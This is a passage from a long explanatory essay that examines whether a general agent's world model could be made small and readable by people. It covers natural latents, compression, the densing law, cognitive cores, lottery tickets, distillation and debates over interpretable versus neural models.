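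Both are right about different layers of the model. People can understand the concepts they reason with, but not the machinery that recognizes a cat in a photograph, and a general agent needs both. The critic guessed, with huge uncertainty, that keeping only the layer people can understand would make a model about as useful as one four GPT generations earlier, so a GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. Ruthenis is more hopeful and expects people to be able to understand the whole finished model.

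### Natural latents

Ruthenis takes the theory behind his second premise from John Wentworth and Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that make the same predictions must also share concepts. A latent is something an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. A natural latent Λ over two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ meets two conditions:

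$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

The first, mediation, means that someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about either observation from the other. The second, redundancy, means that Λ can be determined from either observation alone. H is the average number of bits still needed to determine Λ, and ε is a small allowance for error. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over two distant portions of the gas. The temperature can be determined from either portion, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion provide no further information about those in the other.

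The conditions are easy to check in an example with two coins. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks one at random and tosses it 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the afternoon. The morning's results predict the afternoon's well, but only because they show which coin was picked, so the identity of the coin satisfies mediation. Either batch alone also identifies the coin almost perfectly, since the chance that the 10% coin gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses is less than one in $10^{22}$.

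Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The batches are independent given the exact bias, but the exact bias can't be worked out from either batch. The majority result, heads or tails, is usually the same in both batches, but knowing it doesn't make them independent, because someone who saw 900 heads in the first would still expect about 900 in the second.

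Suppose a natural latent exists and Alice uses it, while Bob uses any latent that satisfies mediation. If they agree on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent can in principle be worked out from Bob's. Bob's latent must contain all the information that the two observations share, which includes Alice's latent because either observation reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, so Alice's is guaranteed to be recoverable from his only if it can be recovered from each observation alone.

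The same step of the proof shows why the theorem does not constrain the size of a latent. The theorem still holds if Bob's latent is $X_1$, which is a full recording of one observation rather than a summary. It also guarantees only that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, not that anyone could find it. The translation would exist even if Bob encrypted his recording.

The theory was still changing in 2026. A latent can satisfy a weaker kind of redundancy, in which each observation makes the other useless for estimating the latent but doesn't reveal its exact value. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a room cold enough to fog a mirror and give someone goosebumps. If both happen below the same temperature, seeing the goosebumps adds nothing to what the mirror shows, but neither reveals the exact temperature.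 Whether the room is below that temperature is a natural latent in the strict sense. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, so does a strict one that is nearly as good, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it.

A year later Lorell, working with AI models, produced a new proof that a computer could check. It guarantees a strict latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the weaker one. If the weaker latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the strict one could have an error of up to 1.77 bits, so the bound is useless for a latent that holds only one bit. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2.

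All these theorems assume that some kind of latent exists, so they can't show that latents are common in the world. Everyday concepts don't easily qualify as natural latents. Ruthenis points out in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) that a single atom of a dog isn't enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not a natural latent over the dog's atoms. He proposes that it is one over larger features such as the skull, the bark and the DNA, each of which is enough to identify a dog for someone who already knows that they are dealing with an ordinary animal and not, say, a statue.

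### Whether the shortest description is the organised one

The third premise links organisation to size. Ruthenis describes a toy shop's list of products, in which a LEGO car is both a toy car and a construction toy. The list could describe every product in full, but it would be shorter if it stated once what all toys have in common, once what all toy cars have in common, and so on, so that each product's entry contained only what is peculiar to that product. In general, if two parts of the world share information, storing that information once in a summary saves space.

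Storing shared information only once saves more when the things being described have more in common. In the example of the two coins, describing each batch of tosses separately takes about 48 bits, or 96 for both. One of the 48 bits identifies the coin, so storing that bit only once reduces the total to 95. The summary is, for practical purposes, a perfect natural latent, yet nearly all the bits record how particular tosses fell. An agent can drop those bits if it doesn't care about particular tosses, but it has to keep any particular facts it needs, such as the prices in a shop.

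Ruthenis also found a case in which his hierarchy is longer than it needs to be. An example is tossing two fair coins and recording whether they match. Knowing the result of only one coin doesn't help predict whether they match, so the match is a feature of the pair, and his method gives it a separate entry. The description then takes three bits, although two are enough to determine all three values. He calls this a major inconvenience and hopes to resolve it by counting the patterns among the variables as part of what the model has to describe, but says that this idea may be confused.

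Brevity and usefulness are bound to conflict, because a useful reference work includes conclusions that readers could derive from earlier pages, to save them the effort. A reader of *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* (2025) advised Ruthenis to study the genetics of intelligence directly, partly because a textbook written to teach would be easier to learn from than a description written to be short. Ruthenis replied that in complex fields a general method often beats a specialised one, and gave language models as an example. That may be a good reason to work on general methods, but it doesn't show that the shortest description would be easy to learn from.

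The most damaging objection to the third premise came from a reader of a later part of the series. If the basic laws of physics are very simple, those laws and a starting state are enough to generate the whole history of the universe. Adding cells, companies or any other high-level concept would only make the description longer. Ruthenis conceded the point as stated and offered the reader $20 for it. He then suggested a way round it, though he called his reasoning raw. In many systems, tiny differences in the starting state grow with time, so predicting further ahead requires more decimal places. At some point, describing the large structures that appear later might take less space than writing out all those digits.

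Ruthenis has a better reply if the model must produce answers within a time limit. Computing them from the laws of physics and a starting state is far too slow, so the shortest model that is fast enough may well be one that uses concepts such as temperature or companies. But a time limit can also favour a stored list of answers, as with Rule 30, which makes the model longer without making it better organised.

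*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which compares ways of storing information by how much someone has to fetch to answer each of many questions, as if the information were in books and answering each question required certain volumes. This measure rewards organisation directly, and a model that scores well on it need not be the shortest. An argument built on it would therefore support the claim that a well-organised model exists, but would not show that the model is small.

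### Whether people could read the result

An efficient compression program might invent its own language, which could be as foreign to people as a neural network's. Ruthenis answers that if the program measures length in Python, it has to define any new language in Python first, and the definition counts towards the total length. The shortest definition would build up new terms in small steps, each using only terms already defined. A reader could pick any part of the model, follow its definitions back to plain Python, then work forwards again, learning the terms on the way. He expects the result to contain some of the tricks programmers use to shorten code, and thinks practical tinkering could remove them. But a fully compressed file looks pseudorandom, which suggests that the last reductions in length may reduce legibility the most.

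He also argues that this measure rules out neural networks, because a definition in Python would have to list every parameter. That is wrong for networks that a program can retrain. A short file can contain training code and a string of corrections, which the computer uses to build the network while it unpacks the data, as Alice and Bob did with their picture labels. Fabrice Bellard's NNCP, one of the strongest programs on a long-running test of text compression, works this way and compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 107 megabytes. People can read its code, but what it learns about the text exists only in the network built during unpacking, whose parameters never appear in the file.

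Ruthenis could reply that NNCP is far from the shortest description, and that a much better program would find the underlying readable structure. That may be true, but nobody can check, because no procedure can compute the shortest description. The best current methods are evidence against this reply.

### Whether a computer could find it in time

Ruthenis thinks the computation is feasible mainly because people do it. Children build world models with brains that run on about 20 watts. The comparison only partly supports him, because no one has ever written out their whole world model in a form that other people can read.

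His other reason is mistaken. He infers from the language constant that legibility would add only a fixed amount of computation, but the constant limits only the added length. An interpreter does extra work for every step of the program it runs, so if it takes 50 steps to imitate one, a program that runs for a billion steps takes 50 billion. Someone also has to rewrite the program to make it readable, and the constant doesn't limit how long that takes.

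Finding the model is a bigger problem than either. Trying every program is hopelessly slow, as it was for Legg's short predictor. Ruthenis's method, as he first states it, looks for shared information in every possible group of variables. A hundred variables form about $10^{30}$ groups, and even a small black-and-white picture has thousands of variables, one per pixel. He accepts that this version is intractable and that a working one would need rules of thumb for choosing which groups to try.

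Finding those rules is the least developed part of the plan. A program needs many examples of dogs to learn the concept of a dog, but it already needs the concept to pick out dogs in raw data, where they appear from different angles and in different places. Ruthenis describes this circular problem in *Part 3* of his series and says he has only preliminary ideas about how to solve it.

### The program-induction objection

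Cole Wyeth raised a broader doubt in the comments on the *Research Agenda*. Wyeth argued that the plan needs a revolution in program induction (finding a program that produces given data), or even a complete solution to it, because the readable world model would be a program that a computer inferred from data about everything.

Ruthenis replied that almost any ambitious project sounds impossible when described in the terms of the wrong field. Before the car, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. A geometry problem that gives messy equations in coordinates may take a few easy steps with the right theorem. He planned to reach the same result with tools such as natural latents and recent advances in deep learning, rather than by improving the existing tools of program induction.

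Ruthenis has a related answer to people who point out that earlier symbolic systems failed. Those systems searched by moving from one symbolic structure to another, and small changes to such a structure rarely lead to a better one. Neural networks are easier to search because training can adjust every parameter a little at a time. He wants the finished product to be symbolic, but accepts any method of producing it.

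Wyeth was not persuaded. He argued that researchers in program induction have used neural networks for years and cognitive scientists have proposed hierarchical concepts for decades, so neither idea gives Ruthenis an advantage over them. Wyeth also asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. He thought this work indicated, at most, that an interpretable world model might be possible in principle. Ruthenis welcomed the question but chose to answer it privately, because he was wary of describing his advantage in public.

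The car is a fair analogy for how breakthroughs can happen, but slower cars already worked before anyone drove at 120 kilometres an hour. The equivalent here would be a program that takes raw data from a modest but messy domain and writes a readable model that predicts as well as a neural network. Without such a program, Wyeth's objection stands as a judgement about difficulty, though it doesn't show that the readable model can't exist.

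### Do networks converge on the same structure?

If the world's structure favours certain summaries, different learners should find the same ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they increasingly do, and Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as evidence of shared concepts. For each picture in a captioned set, Huh and colleagues compared the picture's closest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's closest neighbours in a language model. The neighbours overlapped more for better language models, even though the vision and language models had been trained on different kinds of data. The best score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

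Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's internal representations into another's without matching pairs to learn from, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks' representations aren't actually similar. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained.

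Shared neighbours could come from the structure of the world, as Wentworth and Lorell would expect. They could also come from the training data, since people took the photographs and wrote the text, and chose subjects that matter to people. Either way, agreement is not evidence of a small model, because long descriptions can also agree perfectly, as two copies of a telephone directory do.

Other experiments suggest that the knowledge in language models is less well organised than the argument requires. Ruthenis's earlier post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, describes a technique that changes a single fact inside a model, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. After an edit that moves the tower to Rome, the model places it there when asked about the tower, but doesn't mention it when asked about Rome. Similarly, an edit to a fact about cheese doesn't carry over to particular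 cheeses. In a hierarchy that stores each fact once, both changes would follow automatically. Ruthenis suspects that researchers haven't yet found the proper world model in these systems, or that one forms only in more capable systems. Both are possible, but until someone finds such a world model, these results are evidence against his argument.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test because we already know its short description. Newton's law of gravity takes one line, and a program that uses it to simulate a solar system fits in a kilobyte. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where planets in simulated solar systems would go next. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

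They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If the network's knowledge had been organised around Newton's law, this extra training should have been enough, but it predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to rely on many local rules of thumb that happened to give good predictions on its original task.

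Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that training has found the short structure behind the data, even when that structure is one line long. The experiment doesn't measure the size of what the network learned, which may be far less than its 109 million parameters could hold. It also doesn't show that networks can't find the law. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs, after which it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, they found quantities inside it that matched Newton's forces.

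That last restriction helps because a planet's motion depends only on its current position and velocity, and the researchers knew this in advance. For a shop or a kitchen, nobody knows which restrictions would lead a network to the shortest description, or whether that description would be nearly as short as Newton's.

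## How small capable neural networks have become

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest description of a general agent's world model, but engineers lower the upper bound on that length whenever they build a smaller network that does what a larger one did. They have done this often in the past few years, even as the largest networks kept growing.

### The size of current models

The largest networks that anyone can download have between one and two trillion parameters. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion, which take up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K2.6 is about the same size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

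These networks use only a small share of their parameters for each token, because their layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and the network picks a few of them each time. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, less than 5% of its total. The number used determines how much computing each token takes, but leaving the other blocks out of the file would lose whatever they store. When Li tested 41 networks of this kind on obscure facts, total size accounted for about 67% of the variation in their scores, compared with 41% for the number of parameters used per token.

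OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li estimates them from how many obscure factual questions each model answers correctly, and at first put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) then found that the scoring code had inflated small models' scores, and that around a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's corrected estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The same method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of its estimate for the older Opus 4.5, probably because the newer model more often declines to answer.

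### The densing law

A network released today can usually match an older one several times its size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how fast this happens. They trained six small reference networks, with between 5 million and 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts from a network's size how much probability it will give to the right answers on a test. A second formula, fitted with the help of published models, turns that probability into a test score. Working backwards through both formulas gives a model's effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference network trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same score. The model's capability density is

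$$\rho(M) = \frac{\hat{N}(S_M)}{N_M}$$

where $N_M$ is the model's actual number of parameters, $S_M$ is its score and $\hat{N}(S_M)$ is its effective size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference network with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models from their scores on five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In one example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion released four months earlier. The study's 2025 journal version gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

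The reference networks all have fewer than a billion parameters, so the effective size of a large model is an extrapolation. The measure also assumes a trillion training tokens, so when newer models train on more than ten trillion, as many do, it counts the benefit as density. That is reasonable if the question is how small a finished network can be, but each further trillion tokens helps less than the last. The test questions are public, so they may also have been in the newer models' training data. The researchers have a stake in the result, too. Half work at a company, ModelBest, and half at Tsinghua University, which says the team has released a series of dense models for phones and other small devices.

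The trend can't simply be extended. Halving every 3.5 months for three years would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model to about 56 million parameters, but Li notes that models with 135 million and 270 million parameters score close to chance on standard knowledge tests. In Li's own example, a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on such a test, which means the required size halved only about every eleven months.

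Even at this slower rate, the change is noticeable on an ordinary computer. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that would run on a MacBook Pro and found that its score on a general index of AI ability rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. One of the models it lists, Gemma 4, has 26 billion parameters, fits in 14 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter, and scores 31. GLM-4.6, an older and much larger model, scores 33 but takes 110 gigabytes even after its parameters are rounded to between two and three bits each.

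### Facts and skills

The densing law combines scores from different kinds of test. Li estimated separately for each kind how much the scores of models of a given size rise each month. The first two tests in this table depend heavily on reasoning, and the last two depend almost entirely on remembering facts.

| Test | Models compared | Gain per month at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
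| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

At the rate in the first row, a model of a given size gains about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond. If the densing law held for obscure facts, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 points a month, but the data rule out that rate.

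Companies train the networks on problems that resemble the tests, so the networks may be getting better at exams rather than at reasoning in general. But the rows differ too much to use a single rate for both kinds of ability. A network's parameters hold both facts and skills, and only the part used for skills has clearly been shrinking.

### The cognitive core

If skills can be compressed and facts can't, one way to make a small general agent is to leave out most of the facts. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a race to build a "cognitive core", which he defined as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*).

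Later that year Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a billion parameters might be enough. He argued that a random page from a training set is mostly rubbish, such as lists of share prices, and that today's networks are large because they have to compress all of it. With better data, he said, a small network could learn to think and look facts up. Patel asked why he didn't expect the core to shrink to a few million parameters, given how fast models were improving. Karpathy replied that it would still need some knowledge, because nobody can think well while looking everything up.

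A billion parameters at 2 bits each hold 250 megabytes, twice Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. Karpathy's billion-parameter figure is therefore plausible for storage, but this calculation doesn't show how much capacity reasoning needs.

In *The secret of lightness*, the programmer and novelist Sloan (2026) expects a capable "programmatic reasoner" with about 30 billion parameters, arguing that nobody yet understands how to train language models. Like Karpathy's figure, this is a guess, and Sloan raises the objection that the human brain has hundreds of trillions of connections.

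Nobody has built a cognitive core, but Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, is a partial test of the idea. It has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft used other language models to write much of its training text to teach it reasoning. According to Microsoft, Phi-4 scored 80.4% on a test of competition mathematics and 56.1% on GPQA, compared with 74.6% and 50.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of recalling short facts from memory, Phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%. Part of that gap is because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline to answer when unsure. Even so, a network can evidently be good at exam reasoning while storing few obscure facts.

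The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that intelligence can be separated very far from knowledge. He accepts that many tasks call for a small store of knowledge, to save computation, but thinks that someone equally clever who knew much less would in practice be "kind of dumb", as young people often are. Phi-4's exam results don't answer this objection, because an exam question normally supplies the relevant facts and leaves out the rest. A doctor has to notice that a rash and a recent holiday may be related before knowing what to look up, and won't search for a disease they have never heard of.

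### Looking facts up

Search helps a lot when the question is clear. Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that Menlo Research released in 2025, was trained to use a search tool and scored 83.2% on SimpleQA with it, more than twice GPT-4o's score from memory. But every SimpleQA question has one short answer stated on some web page, which is the easiest case for search.

Other researchers build the lookup into training. Yoav Artzi's group trains limited memory language models, which learn to query an outside database for facts that come up in the training text. Training doesn't reward the models for memorizing the answers. According to Artzi (2026), in *Updates*, the first version made facts easier to trace and delete, but it was brittle, had serious trouble scaling, and couldn't express everything the group wanted. The group is working on a new version.

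Hadi Pouransari and colleagues at Apple (2025) added a bank of 4.6 billion parameters to a network with 160 million. For each text, the program picks 18 million of the bank's parameters to suit the subject and adds them to the network. Rare facts end up in the bank, while the small network learns common knowledge and reasoning. The combination did about as well as an ordinary network with more than twice as many parameters as the small one.

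The small network and its bank together are roughly thirty times the size of the network alone, so this design takes much more storage than the ordinary network it matches. It does reduce the number of parameters that have to be in fast memory at any moment. If an agent has to carry its database with it, the database is part of its world model, and moving facts into it does not make the model compact.

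### Seven million parameters

The smallest networks with impressive results solve puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. It drafts an answer, then runs the draft and some working notes through the same two layers many times to improve both. It solved 45% of the public test puzzles, compared with 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

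CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it trains a new network from scratch on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of all the grids, including the missing one. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card and solves 20% of the test puzzles.

Large models have since scored much higher. On hidden puzzles, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 40% for the Tiny Recursive Model and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, the Tiny Recursive Model solved only 8% of the public puzzles.

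Its 45% also depends on training for these particular puzzles. The network trains on other puzzles and on the example grids from the test puzzles, using about a thousand altered versions of each, and learns a separate label for every puzzle. When researchers later replaced the label with a blank one, the network solved nothing. It can't take on a new puzzle without more training, and it can't read a sentence or plan a meal. CompressARC doesn't need to train on other puzzles, but its designers built in facts about this kind of puzzle, for example that a rule usually still works if all the colours are swapped or the grid is turned.

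A tiny network can solve a narrow task because the task's designer has already removed everything irrelevant. Solving an ARC grid, for example, doesn't require telling tires from boots. The size of a general agent would depend on how many such tasks it had to solve and how much their solutions shared. If it needed 10,000 separate skills at 7 million parameters each, the skills alone would take 70 billion parameters, and it would also need some way to choose among them. Sharing parts between skills would reduce that total, but the agent would need more parameters to store facts.

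### Why bigger networks do better

At any given time, larger networks have generally outperformed smaller ones trained with the same care. One possible explanation is that the tasks require more stored content than a small network can hold. Another is that a small solution exists, but training finds it more easily in a large network. If limited storage explains the whole advantage, a general agent's world model has to be large. But a compact model might exist, even though nobody can train one directly, if easier search explains much of the advantage.

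In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one writer argued that the world is full of detail and that nothing can predict text well without capturing it. In mathematics, the writer said, a few principles yield the rest, but in history and biology, deleted facts are hard to recover from what remains. The writer guessed that networks spend most of their capacity on knowledge like history and biology. A commenter replied that more parameters mostly give training a larger space to search for simple solutions. A third participant pointed out that if the commenter were right, people should be able to compress trained language models enormously, and they can't. A well-trained network might learn a general method with a small part of its parameters, but it would then use the others to learn more methods and finally to memorize.

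The commenter's main evidence was the lottery ticket hypothesis. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained networks to recognize small pictures, deleted the weakest connections, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. After repeating this, they found subnetworks with less than 10–20% of the original connections that learned just as well. They suggested that a large network succeeds because it contains a subnetwork with lucky starting values, a "winning ticket", and that a larger network is more likely to contain one. In later tests on bigger networks, the method worked only when the connections were reset to their values from slightly after the start of training, so lucky starting values don't fully explain the result.

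It is also unclear how much a network gains from having more tickets. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes an argument by Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, that the gain depends on how the quality of tickets is distributed. If quality follows a bell curve, adding tickets improves the best one only slowly. But a network with N connections has $2^N$ subnetworks, so the number of tickets grows exponentially with N. If the tickets were independent, the best would lie about $1.2\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations above the average, and quadrupling N would double that distance. Real subnetworks overlap heavily, so the true gain must be smaller.

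Size can help in a third way, by letting a network average many rough answers. In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark trained networks to compute $y = x^2$. They found that wider networks contained more small groups of neurons that each computed the answer roughly, and averaging cancelled some of their errors. The loss fell in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, while an existing theory had predicted $1/N^4$. Many near-copies of the same rough solution add parameters but hardly any description length. Squaring a number is a toy problem, though, and the result may not carry over to language.

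*Neural Thickets* (2026) is better evidence that size makes search easier, since it concerns large models. It reports that small random changes to a large pretrained network often produce a specialist that does better at some task, whereas such specialists are rare in small networks. Making many randomly changed copies, keeping the best few and combining their answers by vote is competitive with standard methods of further training. But the search is easy only after pretraining, and the pretrained network may already contain a great deal.

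### What happens when people shrink a trained network

The LessWrong commenter also cited two studies that found larger networks to be more compressible. Wesley Maddox and colleagues (2020) counted the directions in which changing a network's parameters makes a real difference, and found fewer in larger image classifiers. The third participant objected that they had computed only about 100 directions for networks with up to 1.6 million parameters, which could easily miss most of what a network has learned. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2023) compressed language models, but only ones trained in an unusual, restricted way, and the participant noted that these produced nearly incoherent text. Both objections seem fair.

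Pruning means deleting parameters from a trained network. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed up to 60% of the parameters of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, with hardly any loss in its ability to predict text. But Meta had trained it on only 180 billion tokens, about one per parameter, when the usual recommendation is twenty. A network with so little training has many parameters it doesn't need.

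Quantisation, which rounds a network's parameters to fewer bits, gives a cleaner comparison. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) quantised networks of the same size that had been trained on different amounts of text. Rounding harmed performance more in networks trained on more text, and past a certain point, training on more text made the rounded network worse, as we would expect if training gradually uses up a network's capacity.

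So storage is a large part of why bigger networks predict text better. But a general agent may not need everything they store, because a network trained on the internet stores whatever is there, including the share prices that Karpathy complained about. Size also helps training find good solutions. Qiu and colleagues found that when networks performed equally well, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, which would be strange if larger networks did better only by storing more.

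### Whether a distilled model counts

Distillation, which means training a small network on the outputs of a larger one, can directly test whether the small network lacks room for a skill or training merely fails to find it. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a network with 32 billion parameters and trained it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. The trained network solved 47.0% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same network on solutions written by R1, its model with 671 billion parameters, the network solved 72.6%. The network had room for the skill both times, so the lower score came from the first method's failure to find it. DeepSeek thought the first method might match the second if given enormously more computing power.

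A much smaller student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the same problems, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. But on GPQA, which also requires knowledge of science, GPT-4o scored 49.9% and the student scored 33.8%.

Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density (effective size relative to actual size) than the models they came from, so halving a network's size this way tends to cut its effective size by more than half. A comment on Sturb and LawrenceC's post predicts that a distilled model will know about as many obscure facts as a model of the same size trained for long enough on ordinary text, because both have the same capacity.

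A distilled model counts as an independent case of a small network having some ability, even though it learned from a larger one. It runs without the larger network, so its size alone is an upper bound on the description length of what it does, just as the length of a proof doesn't include the failed attempts that preceded it. But it is no evidence that people could have trained the small network from raw data, because its training depended on the larger network.

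Several small models may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. Separately trained models from different companies almost never gave the same wrong answer, and the typical pair shared none. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, and as several other companies' models, on 36% to 50% of the questions that both models in the pair got wrong, which suggests that it trained heavily on text those models had written. If ten small models all learned from the same teacher model, their success shows only that one set of skills can fit in a small network, and any gap in the teacher's knowledge is likely to appear in all ten.

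## Whether large models can be made readable

DeepSeek's smallest student network could run on a phone, but it still contains 1.5 billion unlabelled numbers. Making a network smaller does little to make it readable, so researchers who want readable models have tried other approaches. Some have a computer write the world model as a program in a language people already know. Others train an ordinary network and then try to work out what its numbers do.

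### What a readable format provides

John Wentworth thought the choice of format mattered much less than people assumed. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he argued that checking whether a node labelled "tree" in a causal diagram tracks trees is no easier than checking whether a neuron that responds to trees does.

One commenter replied that a reader wants to know how a model's parts combine to produce its output, as well as what the parts stand for in the world. Wentworth's argument concerns what the parts stand for, but a program or diagram can still make it easier to follow how they combine. A program synthesis researcher gave the example of software that approximates a trained model with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. Someone asked whether this would work for GPT-3. A reader could trace any single decision through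 such a tree, but would struggle to predict what it would do in a new situation, or over many steps in which it read its own earlier output. The researcher thought that being able to trace a decision was already a victory, and that the same complaint applies to any large software.

Another commenter imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was doing probability calculations on a huge unlabelled diagram. That would be great progress even if nobody could read the diagram, and people who build models as diagrams know this about their models from the start.

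Wentworth also extended his argument to ordinary software, where variables often stop meaning what their names suggest. For example, a programmer might change a shop's code so that `total_price` no longer includes delivery, but forget to rename the variable. He accepted that the problem is much worse when a machine generates the program.

In *Goal*, Mayer proposed avoiding trained networks altogether and designing the algorithms of intelligence directly, so that people could reason about them. Steven Byrnes replied in late 2024 that programmers can't type in every fact, such as the colour of tires, and that a learning algorithm would fill the system with statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer answered that even this would be a big improvement on a neural network, whose internal structure nobody understands. General rules might also make the statements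 easier to read. For example, programmers avoid the "goto" command, which makes a program jump to another line, because code without it is easier to follow whatever the code is about.

Mayer added that people can prove things about Python code more easily than about a network, and can rewrite the code without changing what it does. Byrnes doubted that the proofs would help much, because the real world isn't part of any formal proof system, so no proof can establish what an agent will do there. That is a good objection to proofs of safety, but more modest proofs could still help people understand the code. If an engineer can prove that only 40 lines of a large program change a certain variable, anyone studying that variable can start with those lines.

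Byrnes imagines an image classifier written as five million lines of Python with nonsense variable names. Programmers maintain the Linux kernel, which is several times longer, so length alone doesn't make the classifier's code hopeless to read. The variable names are a greater obstacle, and whether the code could be made readable depends on whether a computer could replace the names with accurate ones.

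### Whether readable models must be weak

The comment citing the Unity game engine as a readable model came from xuan, a PhD student at MIT who works on probabilistic programming, in which programs describe uncertain processes. xuan expected computers to learn readable programs because people design the building blocks. Some researchers were already using ordinary language to guide program synthesis towards concepts that people have words for, and others were training language models to restore meaningful names in obfuscated code. xuan thought readability might reduce performance in recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not in learning, for example, how pieces of furniture fit together.

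Byrnes readily believed that small models, such as a well-known program that learns to draw handwritten characters, could be made readable. He was worried about a model perhaps a billion times more complicated, covering everything from the colour of tires to when to try a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. He asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions of the physicist Ed Witten, or of Martin Luther King writing a speech.

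Gwern added a corollary to the maxim that interpretable models are too simple to be useful: any model that seems both useful and interpretable is really uninterpretable. The maxim is false for many everyday prediction tasks. *How Transparency Changed Over Time* describes a 2018 competition to predict credit risk and explain the predictions. One team built a simple model instead of a black box. It added up scores in two layers and was about as accurate as its rivals. But a loan application has already been reduced to a few meaningful numbers, such as income and missed payments. A photograph consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, and no simple sum over them will detect a tire. The credit example does not refute Byrnes's weaker version of the maxim, that interpretable models are too simple for AGI.

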